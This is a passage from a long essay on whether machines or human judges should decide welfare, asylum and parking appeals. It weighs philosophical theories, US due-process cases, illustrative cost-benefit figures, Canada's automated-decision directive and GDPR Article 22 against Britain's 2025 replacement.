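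Benefit claimants and asylum seekers are badly exposed to such power, since one official's decision can settle whether they can pay the rent or must return to the country they fled. The right to appeal protects them by making officials justify their decisions to someone else. But if a judge accepts a late appeal only out of generosity, the claimant still depends on the judge's goodwill. Republicans, as philosophers call people who share Pettit's view of freedom, would want published criteria for late appeals, reasons for each decision and a way to challenge it. They would therefore disagree with anyone who wants judges to bend the rules freely to fit the case.

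It also suggests an argument for machines, because someone whose appeal is decided by a program with published criteria does not depend on a decision-maker's mood. Niko Kolodny's criticism of Pettit also favours machines. Kolodny thinks people's real objection is to being another person's inferior, and a person can hardly be the social inferior of a program.

But someone always controls the program. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, including that of the corporations behind it. The danger is more direct in benefit appeals, because the DWP is one of the parties. If the government buys and adjusts the tribunal's model, one side helps to choose the judge. An update could make the model stricter about lateness overnight without the claimant ever knowing.

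Stern (2025), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, quotes a UN Special Rapporteur's warning that governments and companies could undercut judicial independence through how they design and train such systems. Stern, who sits on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, also notes that where a government has already politicised its judges, a machine may have advantages over them that it would not have over an independent court.

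Republicans could address much of this danger by having the judiciary own the model, publish its test results and announce every change. Even then, people might have nobody in particular to complain to. Yang, in *Taming the Machine*, describes a similar tension in ordinary bureaucracy: republicans need it to protect people from domination, but it may itself dominate them without any identifiable master.

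### Someone who stands behind the decision

Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, gives a reason to have a person decide each case, in addition to having human control over the system. He writes about judges in appellate courts, but his reasoning also applies to tribunals. He says a judge makes three commitments. She accepts the law as a standard that gives her and the parties reasons to act, undertakes to decide according to that law, and commits herself to the particular decision as what the law requires. These commitments allow her to take responsibility for the result, and the losing party can hold her responsible for it. A machine cannot make them because it cannot reflect on whether to commit to anything.

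Supporters of automation reply that people remain responsible, since someone chose the model, the training data and the cases it would handle. Tasioulas accepts that this responsibility is important, but he says it is different in kind from a judge's. The people who adopt a system answer for it diffusely to everyone it affects, whereas a judge answers directly to the person whose case she decided. An official who bought the tribunal's model could tell the hospital claimant that it handles most late appeals well, but not why nine days at home should have been enough for her.

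Sometimes nobody accepts even diffuse responsibility. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that decided how much care disabled people would receive at home. It cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They and the companies that had supplied it blamed each other.

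Calo and Citron conclude more broadly that automation can undermine an agency's legitimacy. American legislatures hand power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that can neither explain nor adjust its own software has given up both, and Calo and Citron ask why Congress shouldn't hire the software company instead. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from lawsuits, which tend to expose the worst systems, and they want agencies to keep using technology that adds to their expertise. So their argument applies to a tribunal that runs a model it doesn't understand, but perhaps not to one with the staff to test and correct its model.

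Stern raises the jury as a more awkward case for Tasioulas. Jurors give no reasons, and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts their verdicts. She suggests that the real difficulty with automated decisions may be the lack of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of an explanation. Her example shows that people can accept unexplained decisions, but it is less useful as a model for tribunals, because a claimant who loses there can appeal further only on a mistake of law, which would be hard to find without written reasons.

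Tasioulas treats answerability as one value among several and accepts that gains in accuracy or speed might outweigh it. One objection is that real judges often fall short of this ideal. He replies that this needs investigation, but that a system in which the ideal is at least possible has value. That reply offers a claimant some comfort if the judge is conscientious, but not much if the judge signs refusals in bulk.

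### The claimant facing a machine and the claimant in the queue

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, proposed a test for conflicts like the one between answerability and speed. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one somebody could reasonably reject. The approach is called contractualism because it is based on principles that people could agree on without pressure. It compares individual complaints and does not add up many small ones to outweigh a large one. Scanlon was not writing about machine judges, so what follows extends his test.

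Under the first principle, a machine decides all late appeals and its decision is final. The hospital claimant could lose over £9,000 a year, and nobody would have the power to look at her case again. In her case, the state would save only the cost of a judge reading one short file. The saving across all files may be enormous, but under Scanlon's test the state may not weigh that total against her loss, so she can reasonably reject the principle.

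Another claimant, who appealed on time and qualifies for PIP but has waited months without it, could object to the principle that only a judge may decide, however long it takes. Her complaint may be as strong as the first claimant's, because she is certain to go without money while she waits, whereas the first claimant only risks a bad decision. Vos has similarly suggested that people with personal injury claims might prefer to have an AI set their damages by well-established principles rather than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure. On a strict reading of Scanlon's test, the number of people waiting makes no difference, so ministers who cite 120,000 waiting asylum appellants have no better argument than one appellant's long wait would give them.

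Both complaints are weaker under a third principle, which lets a machine decide quickly but has a judge rehear the case of anyone it refuses. Vos thinks automated decisions would be more attractive if people could appeal to a human judge afterwards. The hospital claimant would still have a grievance if she had to request the rehearing herself, because she would face another form and another deadline, and she got into difficulty by missing a deadline. A tribunal could remove that grievance by sending every refusal to a judge automatically. It is hard to see how any appellant could reasonably reject that arrangement.

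A state might pay people to give up their right to appeal. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, imagines a disability scheme that pays claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine learning program search their social media for signs that they are fit for work. If the program finds that they are, their benefits stop and they cannot appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such terms, because the state should not induce vulnerable people to trade away basic rights. A contractualist can agree, because the fact that people sign when they need money for rent is little evidence of which principles they would accept without pressure. The example is a much weaker objection to a quick machine decision that people can appeal to a judge. Pasquale would often object to that too, because he counts human judgment among the core features of due process in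 all but the most trivial or routine cases.

Critics of contractualism say that its test depends entirely on what counts as "reasonably" rejecting a principle. One person would wait a year for a judge and another would not wait a month, and neither seems unreasonable. The objection is fair when the complaints on each side are about equally strong, and the test may then give no answer. But the test still excludes some arguments, such as the appeal to total savings.

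Contractualists also disagree about when to ask the question. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, everybody might choose a machine that is faster and more accurate on average. Afterwards, the woman it misjudged has a complaint that its average performance doesn't answer. For public rules, the better view is that her complaint counts from the start, because the government knows that some appellants will be in hospital when their letters arrive, even if it doesn't know which ones.

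### Listening without deciding

Some people want a human decision-maker because they are in trouble and want somebody to care. On this view, a state that has power over people in distress owes them attention and concern as well as a correct decision. The hospital claimant has just come through a frightening relapse, and the asylum appellant has to describe his torture to strangers. An automated system could decide both cases correctly without giving either person that concern.

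In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese favours automation but thinks the law should consider a right to human empathy, because automated systems could lack feeling even more than bureaucracies do now. He still expects them to be more consistent than officials and less open to corruption. He compares an agency's algorithm to a thermometer. An official who fines a food company for storing its products too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works.

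He stops short of a right to a human decision because, he argues, many human decisions show no empathy, and such a right would preserve the errors and biases of human judgment for the sake of one of its virtues. He would prefer to let machines decide and use the time this saves for human contact. There could be much more such contact, since one study he cites found that American federal employees spend, on average, less than an hour a week communicating with people outside their agencies.

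This plan is weak because it separates listening from deciding. Suppose a kind official phones the hospital claimant, hears about the relapse and says he is sorry, but has no power to admit her appeal. She may well feel worse than if nobody had called. Pasquale cites an old American rule from *Morgan v. United States*, that the one who hears must be the one who decides. The rule makes good sense here because people explain themselves to an official in the hope of changing the outcome.

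Coglianese partly anticipates the problem in a footnote, where he suggests that officials could sometimes override the machine out of mercy. To keep exceptions from undermining the rules, he would allow them only when the system's estimated confidence in its result is low. This limit could exclude the people who most need mercy. A model trained on thousands of late appeals from people who had nine days at home may report very high confidence that nine days are enough, and the official would then have to let the refusal stand.

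Vos argues for human judges, not just for human contact alongside the machine. In the same speech, given at Durham University in May 2025, he said that machines "cannot actually show mercy or sympathy" and cannot laugh or cry. He believes people value these idiosyncratic qualities. But he also took back part of his earlier claim that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. Others had persuaded him that some people may prefer a machine because it takes the emotion out of a decision, even one about the custody of a child or the end of a life.

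The concession matters because sympathy is not always fair. A judge may feel more of it for a claimant who is articulate, likeable or similar to her, and less for an angry man who won't look at her. If sympathy decided cases, that man would have good reason to prefer a machine.

Defenders of empathy can reply that it helps a judge to understand the facts, whichever way she then decides. A judge who can imagine coming home exhausted from hospital, with blurred vision and three weeks' post on the table, will see why the letter stayed unopened, even if she dislikes the claimant. This is a better argument than Vos's remark about laughing and crying, but it makes empathy a means to a good decision. If a machine came to understand the claimant's situation equally well without empathy, the argument would no longer favour the judge. The remaining reason to prefer her would be the comfort of dealing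 with another human being, which people can decline.

### Four views of one late appeal

The disagreements are clearest if the tribunal decides the hospital claimant's case in different ways.

If a program enforces the deadline and rejects a claimant's late appeal, defenders of equity, contractualists and supporters of care all object. A republican objects less to the deadline itself, because it is public and applies to everyone alike. He would object mainly if she had no way to contest the refusal. If a kind judge admits her appeal without giving reasons, it is the republican who objects. She has got what she needed, but the next claimant's result may depend on which judge hears the appeal and that judge's mood.

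Suppose instead that a language model reads the discharge letter and admits the appeal the same afternoon. Aristotle's legislator would presumably be content, and so would the contractualist, since the claimant loses nothing and nobody else waits longer. The republican would accept it if the judiciary controlled the model and published its criteria. Tasioulas could say that the claimant has missed something of value because no judge takes responsibility for the decision, but he allows that other benefits may outweigh this. Coglianese would want her to be able to talk to someone if she wished, but none of them has a strong reason to make her wait for a judge.

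If the model refuses her, all four theories favour having a person review the case before the refusal takes effect. The model may have missed what makes her unusual, and somebody should answer to her for the decision. What she could lose matters far more than the judge's time, and because she is ill, she may need to explain herself in a conversation. The agreement between the theories strengthens the conclusion considerably, because someone who rejects any one of them can still reach it from another.

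For short delays, the state could use a simpler solution and admit every appeal that is less than a month late without asking why. The hospital claimant would then have a right to appeal and would not need a sympathetic judge or a clever model, an advantage that should matter most to the republican. A claimant who was five weeks late would still have to rely on equity.

When a case still needs a person, the four views imply different requirements. Supporters of equity want someone with the power to make an exception, and republicans want that power tied to published criteria and written reasons. Contractualists want a prompt decision, and care ethicists want a conversation first. A judge who phoned the claimant, asked about the nine days, decided that week and sent her two paragraphs of reasons would largely satisfy all four. Having a person make the decision is not enough, since an adjudicator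 who confirmed the machine's refusal without opening the discharge letter would satisfy none of them.

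## Why might a traffic ticket be left to a machine and an asylum claim not?

The simplest reason to divide appeals by their stakes is that judges' time is scarce, and the state should spend it where mistakes do the most damage. A tribunal can afford to have a judge phone an appellant who stands to lose £9,000 a year. If judges also phoned every driver who disputes a £70 parking penalty, the calls would soon cost more than the penalties were worth.

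The reasoning depends on two assumptions: that people make fewer mistakes than machines, and that someone can tell in advance which cases are small.

### Where Vos draws the line

Geoffrey Vos has argued for something like this division for several years. In 2023, he thought AI might at some stage take "some (at first, very minor) decisions", always with the option of an appeal to a human judge (Montgomery, 2023, *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*).

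In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Vos, 2026), a speech at the Old Bailey in February, Vos said that courts should not spend as much on the smallest disputes as on the most serious, and that most people will accept rougher justice over £50 than over millions. He expects people to want machines for minor disputes once they see how much time and money this saves. But he thinks human judges must be central to final decisions that affect people's lives, unless the people concerned have accepted another method in advance.

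Vos seems willing to leave even large disputes to machines if they are mechanical enough. In *What a difference a year makes* (Vos, 2025), he again proposed letting AI decide personal injury damages, which can run into millions when someone needs lifelong care. As in a parking appeal, earlier cases or fixed rules largely settle the answer. He has also said that many property disputes "could be amenable to machine-made decision-making", according to Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes*.

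Vos also worries that human thought would gradually stop influencing the law, because a model reflects the state of knowledge when its makers trained it. This concern separates asylum from parking better than money does, because parking law, unlike asylum law, can go unchanged for years without hurting many people. Until 2010, British tribunals could send a gay man back to a country that persecuted gay people if they thought he could reasonably tolerate hiding his sexuality there. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *HJ (Iran)*. A model trained on the earlier decisions might have kept applying the old test until somebody intervened.

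In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), Vos says people should give up a human judicial decision only with fully informed consent, and only after Parliament has carefully debated and changed the law. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), a lecture he gave in Sydney in August, he treats resisting machine judgments made without consent as essential to the rule of law. The stakes-based split would give neither a driver appealing a parking ticket nor an asylum appellant a choice. On Vos's view, the driver could refuse to let a machine decide, and the asylum appellant could presumably choose a machine if legislation allowed it.

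*Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Vos, 2026) predicts that machines will at first decide routine cases only if the parties agree, but that people will soon agree as a matter of course because it is so much quicker and cheaper. That may be harmless between two companies. In a welfare or asylum appeal, though, one party is the government, which can make the wait for a human decision so long that almost anyone would agree to the machine.

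Vos is much more willing to accept AI in decisions that come before an appeal. He accepts that a government may use it to set a pension or a benefit, because the person affected can ask a court to review or overturn the result. A final judicial decision, which he called "the end of the road" in the Durham speech, is different because nobody can challenge it. That is a good reason to keep a person on the tribunal, but a weaker reason to keep one in the DWP's internal review, which a machine could carry out without removing anyone's access to a judge. Vos's argument also depends on people appealing wrong decisions, and someone too ill to open her post may not.

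Other senior judges draw the line elsewhere. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, suggested in November 2026 that AI might act as a specialist first-instance decision-maker, with a human court reviewing its decisions. He named welfare determinations as a possible field, along with planning and regulation, according to Hilborne (2026) in *Sales*. He was therefore open to using AI in a field that people who favour dividing cases by their stakes would reserve for humans, although "determinations" could mean first decisions as well as appeals.

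Sir Colin Birss, the judge chosen to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, is stricter about what judges may do now. His position statement of October 2026 says that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" (quoted in Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must also verify and approve every output. On its face, this rules out machine decisions in disputes over £50 as well as in asylum claims.

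Lord Briggs, another Supreme Court judge, thinks the decision to replace judges with machines belongs to the people, not to judges. In *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), he calls it a democratic question, "for taxpayers in particular". He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people who use AI to write them without a lawyer, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund enough judges to hear them. He is right that Parliament should decide. But taxpayers who can imagine getting a parking ticket will rarely imagine claiming asylum, so a vote guided by what people want for themselves could easily keep human judges for parking tickets and leave asylum claims to machines.

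Vos himself warns that a heavy caseload may push a country towards machine decisions without enough thought about whether they suit the cases. Britain's asylum queue creates this pressure in the appeals where a mistake can do the most harm.

### Goldberg and Mathews

For half a century, American constitutional law has required more procedure when people have more to lose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged how the city stopped their payments. A caseworker reviewed the case and the recipient could object in writing, but the city gave recipients a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone who loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while she waits.

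The Court also said that the recipient must be able to speak for herself at the hearing and question hostile witnesses, and that an impartial decision-maker must give reasons. Written objections were not enough, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to use them. Where credibility was in issue, the Court called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". That criticism would apply to a language model that only reads the file, but less to one that could interview the claimant.

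Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend the rule to disability benefits. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. The Court set out a test that American judges still use, which weighs three factors. The first is the person's interest in what she stands to lose. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it from her, along with the probable value of extra safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

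Eldridge lost on all of these. His benefit did not depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that losing it for a time would hurt him less than it would hurt someone on welfare. It thought disability decisions usually rested on standard medical reports and seldom on whether the claimant was telling the truth. He could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, though the wait was typically more than a year.

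According to Justice Brennan's dissent, Eldridge had in the meantime lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The Court had judged how much he stood to lose by the type of benefit he received, which was a bad guide in his case. Its view of the evidence would also fit PIP badly, since a diagnosis alone is seldom enough to decide a claim.

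Still, the test explains why a driver might get fewer procedural protections than an asylum seeker. A parking penalty is small, a timestamped photograph leaves less room for error than a disputed account of torture, and a hearing for every driver would be expensive.

Neither case settles whether a person has to decide, because the justices took that for granted. A court applying the *Mathews* test to the question would have to treat a human judge as a safeguard and value that safeguard by the errors it prevented. A judge who prevented none would add nothing under this test, however much the appellant stood to lose. Jerry Mashaw, who argued that people lose self-worth when they cannot explain themselves, criticised the *Mathews* decision in a 1976 article, *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus*. He thought the Court had valued procedure only for its results and had left out dignity.

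### The arithmetic

The cost-benefit part of this reasoning fits on one line. Suppose a machine decides appeals more cheaply than a person but makes more mistakes. Automation is then worth it when:

saving per case > extra error rate × harm per error

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. In a ticket appeal, using a machine saves £79. The machine errs in two more cases per hundred than a human adjudicator, and each error costs a driver £60. The expected extra harm is 0.02 × £60, or £1.20 per case, so automation has a net benefit of £77.80 per case.

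In an asylum appeal, the machine saves 2,000 and again errs two percentage points more often. An error does harm worth 500,000, because it may send someone back to torture. The expected extra harm is 0.02 × 500,000, or 10,000, so each automated appeal produces an expected net loss of 8,000. The saving would justify using the machine only if it made no more than four extra errors per thousand appeals.

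So far the formula supports the stakes-based split. But suppose the machine improves until it errs two percentage points *less* often than the human. The extra error rate is now minus two percentage points, and the state gains from better decisions as well as from the saving.

| Invented figures, in pounds per case | Saving | Harm per error | Net gain if the machine errs 2 points more | Net gain if the machine errs 2 points less |
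|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ticket appeal | 79 | 60 | 77.80 | 80.20 |
| Asylum appeal | 2,000 | 500,000 | −8,000 | 12,000 |

The case for automating traffic tickets hardly changes, while asylum goes from the worst candidate for automation to by far the best. High stakes make any difference in accuracy matter more, whether people or machines are more accurate. Anyone who reserves asylum appeals for people because mistakes are so terrible must therefore believe that people make fewer of them, or at least fewer of the worst kind. Whether they do is an empirical question. If people make more mistakes, keeping human judges for Britain's 120,000 waiting appellants would mean 2,400 more wrong decisions at the invented rate.

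Someone who thinks no saving could justify wrongly returning one more person to torture must reject a machine that makes slightly more of these errors than a judge, however cheap it is. By the same principle, she must accept a machine that makes slightly fewer, even if it costs more than the judge.

Total error rates can mislead, though, because wrongly refusing a refugee is usually much worse than wrongly accepting someone who would have been safe at home. Suppose a wrongful refusal does harm valued at 500,000 and a wrongful grant 50,000. A new machine makes three percentage points fewer wrongful grants than the judge but one point more wrongful refusals, so it is more accurate overall. But the extra refusals add 5,000 of expected harm per case, and the avoided grants remove only 1,500. The net increase of 3,500 is more than the 2,000 saved by using the machine, so the judge is still the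 better choice. A government that announced only the machine's overall accuracy would hide the increase in wrongful refusals.

Counting the harm from delay can also reverse the answer. The 2,000 covers what the state saves, but not the harm a year's wait does to an appellant who is not allowed to work. If a quick decision spared him harm worth 9,000, the benefit of automation would rise to 11,000, outweighing even the 10,000 of extra harm from the less accurate machine. Appointing more judges could bring much of the same benefit without the machine's extra errors.

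In the ticket example, the saving of 79 is larger than the whole harm of an error, so by the formula a machine would be worth using even if it decided every appeal wrongly. So would rejecting every appeal unread. The formula leaves something out, probably the effect of appeals on the council. A council that knows an adjudicator may overturn its penalties has a reason to put up clear signs and check its cameras. If the machine stopped catching bad tickets, the council could issue more of them, and the harm would spread to drivers who never appealed. Even cheap appeals therefore have to be decided well enough to discourage the council from issuing bad tickets.

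Volume also matters less than the phrase "high-volume, low-stakes" suggests. Doubling the number of appeals doubles both the total savings and the total harm, so the balance between them stays the same. A large caseload helps mainly by spreading the fixed cost of building and testing a system. But asylum and disability benefits have large caseloads too, so volume does not distinguish them from parking.

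### Does the dignity argument forbid automated parking tickets?

If machines become more accurate, supporters of human judges will need reasons other than accuracy. One such reason is that someone should be accountable for disbelieving an appellant. This applies to a driver who says his passenger had fallen ill as well as to a man who says the police tortured him.

Few people think that an automated parking appeal violates anyone's dignity. Critics can therefore object that the dignity argument rules out something harmless, which suggests that one of its premises is wrong. Supporters usually want to allow automated parking appeals while still opposing automated asylum decisions.

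One reply is that asylum and welfare appeals judge a person's credibility and needs, while a ticket appeal judges an event. This is often true. Suppose a photograph shows a car on a double yellow line, and the driver says the line had worn away. A machine can compare the photograph with the council's records and reject the appeal because he was wrong about the line, without finding that he lied.

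The reply describes typical cases, but many appeals are not typical. The driver with the sick passenger needs someone to believe him, and so does the woman who says her brother was driving when the camera flashed. Some welfare appeals depend on whether the authority added up four payslips correctly, not on anyone's honesty or health. The Supreme Court's contrast between welfare and disability benefits had the same weakness. Questions about a person's honesty or need arise in nearly every type of appeal, though far more often in some than in others.

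Anyone who takes the reply seriously should therefore divide appeals by the question they raise rather than by how much is at stake. People who want a human in every welfare appeal would need another reason to include appeals about payslips.

Another reply is that disrespect comes in degrees. Being wrongly disbelieved about a parked car is annoying, but being wrongly disbelieved about torture is an outrage, so the state may tolerate the first to save public money but not the second. This fits most people's reactions and doesn't assume that all tickets are alike. But if savings can outweigh a little disrespect, better or faster decisions might outweigh a lot of it. A supporter who gives this reply can no longer say that machines should be rejected however accurate they are. He has to compare the wrong of being judged by a machine with the wrong of being sent back to danger by a judge's mistake.

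The state could also just believe the driver. In the invented figures, a human decision costs 79 more than a machine's, while the penalty is around 60, so cancelling the ticket would be cheaper than having a person decide whether the driver was honest. A council could have its machine accept any excuse that would justify cancellation if true, perhaps once every two years for each driver, and pass later excuses to a person. The machine would then never have to decide whether a driver was lying, though some drivers would cheat and the council would lose a little money.

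A government could give drivers the benefit of the doubt when they appeal a ticket, but no government would grant asylum to everyone whose story would qualify them if it were true. It has to decide whom to believe, so it needs a person who can be held accountable for disbelieving an applicant. This explains the difference without assuming that a driver's dignity is worth less than a refugee's. It also supports a narrower rule than the usual division by how much is at stake, because it lets machines decide small appeals only if the state gives people the benefit of the doubt.

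### Small disputes in practice

Supporters of automation often point to eBay, whose online system handles disputes between buyers and sellers. Vos cites the company's claim that it resolves 60 million a year. He said in London in February that this took 48 hours, and in Sydney in August that it took 24 and that 90% of disputes needed no human intervention. If those figures are right, people are still involved in about six million disputes a year.

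Vos thinks the courts should pay attention to such a popular service. Its popularity does show that people will let software handle an argument over a pair of shoes, but it is weaker evidence about deciding appeals. An eBay dispute can end because the seller gives a refund or the parcel turns up, without anyone ruling on who was right. Both sides also chose to trade on eBay and can go elsewhere next time, while a driver cannot take his parking ticket to a different council.

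The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside the courts, offers something closer to a judge. According to Vos, it announced an AI arbitrator in December 2025 for two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents. He was unsure whether the maximum value was $25,000 or $50,000. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator tests the reasoning before the award becomes final. The Association therefore keeps a person in charge of the result even when two businesses have agreed to use the system and all the evidence is on paper.

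The district court of Oost-Brabant, in the south of the Netherlands, ran a pilot to find out whether AI could help its judges with appeals against traffic fines. Dutch traffic fines suit such a test because most are administrative penalties, and the cases are numerous and raise the same issues repeatedly. The judge still made the decision, so the pilot is evidence that a court considered traffic appeals a sensible place to start, but it does not show that a machine can be left to decide them.

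Reports of mach[ine judges can be exaggerated. In 2019, newspapers around the world reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, but the Estonian justice ministry later denied having any such project. Machines issue huge numbers of traffic penalties, but well-documented examples of a public tribunal letting a machine decide the appeal are hard to find, so the proposal to use machines for low-stakes appeals is less tested than it may sound.

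Canada has gone furthest in turning stakes into a formal rule, though it did so for decisions by federal departments generally rather than for appeals. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, a department must complete a long questionnaire before it uses an automated system. The questions cover such things as the system's likely effect on people's rights, health and finances, and how long that effect would last. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

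| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | A machine |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | A machine |
| III | High impact, hard to reverse and continuing | A person |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and permanent | A person |

In choosing which appeals to leave to a machine, whether a mistake can be undone matters more than the sum in dispute. A council can refund a wrongly paid penalty, but a tribunal cannot undo what happens to a man it sends back to his torturers. Benefits fall in between. The government can pay arrears, but these come too late for a family that has already lost its house, as Eldridge's had.

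The Canadian scheme has a weakness in how it sets a system's level. A department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and if it has taken enough precautions, such as consultation and data checks, it may deduct 15% from the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% of the maximum would be at level III, but the deduction would lower its score to 46.75% and move it to level II, where a machine may decide alone. The levels are supposed to describe how easily an error can be reversed for the person who suffers it, and the precautions don't change that, though they may well make errors rarer.

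### When a small fine is not small

The levels and the phrase "low-stakes appeals" also apply to whole systems, but a penalty that is trivial for most drivers can be serious for some. The law firm Hogan Lovells makes the same point about civil disputes in a commentary on Vos's argument, saying that a claim that looks modest can matter a great deal to a vulnerable person or a small business.

Poverty is the most obvious reason. A single adult on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people with low incomes, has roughly £100 a week for everything except rent, so a £70 penalty takes most of a week's money. Finland links its larger speeding fines to income, and in 2023 it fined the millionaire Anders Wiklöf €121,000, but he probably had less at stake than the person on Universal Credit.

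Small fines can also grow. If a driver in England neither pays a council penalty nor challenges it in time, the council can increase it by 50%, register the debt with the county court and send bailiffs, whose fees may exceed the original penalty. People who are ill, frightened of official letters or unable to pay are among the most likely to let this happen.

In the United States, a parking ticket can lead to jail. The Department of Justice's 2015 *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* describes a woman who parked illegally once in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2007 and received two tickets and a $151 fine, plus fees. She was sometimes homeless and missed payments and court dates, and the court responded with arrest warrants and further charges. Over seven years, police arrested her twice and she spent six days in jail. By the end of 2014, she had paid $550 and still owed $541.

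Losing a driving licence can do as much damage. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the US Supreme Court applied the *Mathews* test to the case of a truck driver whose licence Illinois had revoked after repeated traffic offences. It held that he had no right to a hearing before the revocation, because the state's rules made such decisions "largely automatic" and a written objection could deal with clerical errors. The Court also noted that Illinois made special provision for hardship and for people who drove for a living, without which the judgment would look much harsher.

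Sorting appeals by category also makes the opposite mistake of sending minor cases to people. An appeal over whether a benefit should have started three days earlier may involve less money than a parking ticket, but under the proposal a person must still decide it. That may be justified, because a simple rule leaves officials less room to label inconvenient cases as trivial. But a judge who spends a morning on such an appeal has less time for appellants who have already waited a year.

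A tribunal could reduce both problems by looking at the case as well as the category. Hogan Lovells reads Vos as pointing towards a tiered system, in which a case gets fuller safeguards if the outcome would materially affect someone's rights or welfare. Some triggers would be easy to build. For example, the licensing authority knows when a driver would lose his licence with three more points, so the system could automatically send his case to a person. Hardship is harder to detect, because a parking authority doesn't know who is on benefits, and many drivers would rightly object if it tried to find out.

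Letting people tick a box to ask for a human decision would help, but those who most need it may never open the form. The state can reach more of them by having a person check the case when a small matter becomes serious. For example, a machine might decide the original appeal against a £70 penalty, but the law could require a person to review the case before bailiffs visit or a court issues a warrant.

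That person would need the power to do something useful. The woman in Ferguson twice tried to pay part of what she owed, with payments of $25 and $50. Without any machine involved, the court returned both because it would accept only the full amount.

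## Where does the law require a human decision?

European law does not require that people decide welfare and asylum appeals. It gives everyone a general right not to have their case decided by a machine alone, whether the case concerns a parking penalty or a refusal of asylum, but it allows governments to pass laws that set this right aside. Several have done so. The limits they place on machines usually depend on the stage a case has reached, how much judgment it needs or who wins, and seldom on how much the person could lose.

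### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A council penalty against a driver has a legal effect because the driver then owes money. The sums involved can be small. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice explained what people may learn about automated decisions, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check.

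The right has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable protections for her. Governments rely mainly on legal authorisation. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, explains that Finnish laws that took effect in May 2023 provide the authorisation the GDPR requires.

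Article 22 also gives the person the right, at a minimum, to express her view, contest the decision and have a human at the organisation intervene. Its wording applies these protections only to the exceptions for contracts and consent, which might allow a government to authorise machine decisions without offering human intervention. The Court of Justice largely ruled this out in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), where it said that a national law authorising such decisions must provide at least the same protections.

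The case began when a lender refused someone a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a score that predicted whether the applicant would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation from either of them, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could say that it could not explain the score.

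Public authorities have similarly tried to avoid challenges by denying that they made a decision. Conticelli recounts that when a business in Amsterdam objected to an online message refusing it pandemic support, the authority at first denied that the message was a decision. The city's district court held that it was, so the business could challenge it.

*SCHUFA* might also apply to a private company that rated asylum appellants' credibility for a tribunal. If judges nearly always followed the ratings, producing them could count as a decision even though a judge signed every refusal. This would extend a ruling about lending, but the Court's worry that people would evade the rule applies at least as strongly when the state refuses a claim. The ruling doesn't settle how much a person must add to a machine's output before the decision counts as that person's own.

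Article 22 offers a useful minimum for anyone who wants people to decide serious appeals. But the person who intervenes may work for the authority that refused the claim, need not be a judge, and need not act until the claimant asks.

Article 22 distinguishes between cases mainly by the data they involve. A machine may not base a decision on sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Disability and asylum claims contain a lot of this data, unlike parking penalties, which rarely involve any.

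In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it lists when machine decisions are allowed, rather than stating a right and its exceptions. The proposal would keep the exception for decisions that national law authorises, so it would matter more to banks and insurers than to governments.

### Britain's replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions. It must tell people about a significant decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

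The stricter rule now applies only to decisions based at least partly on sensitive data. A machine may make these alone if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and either is necessary for a contract or has legal authority.

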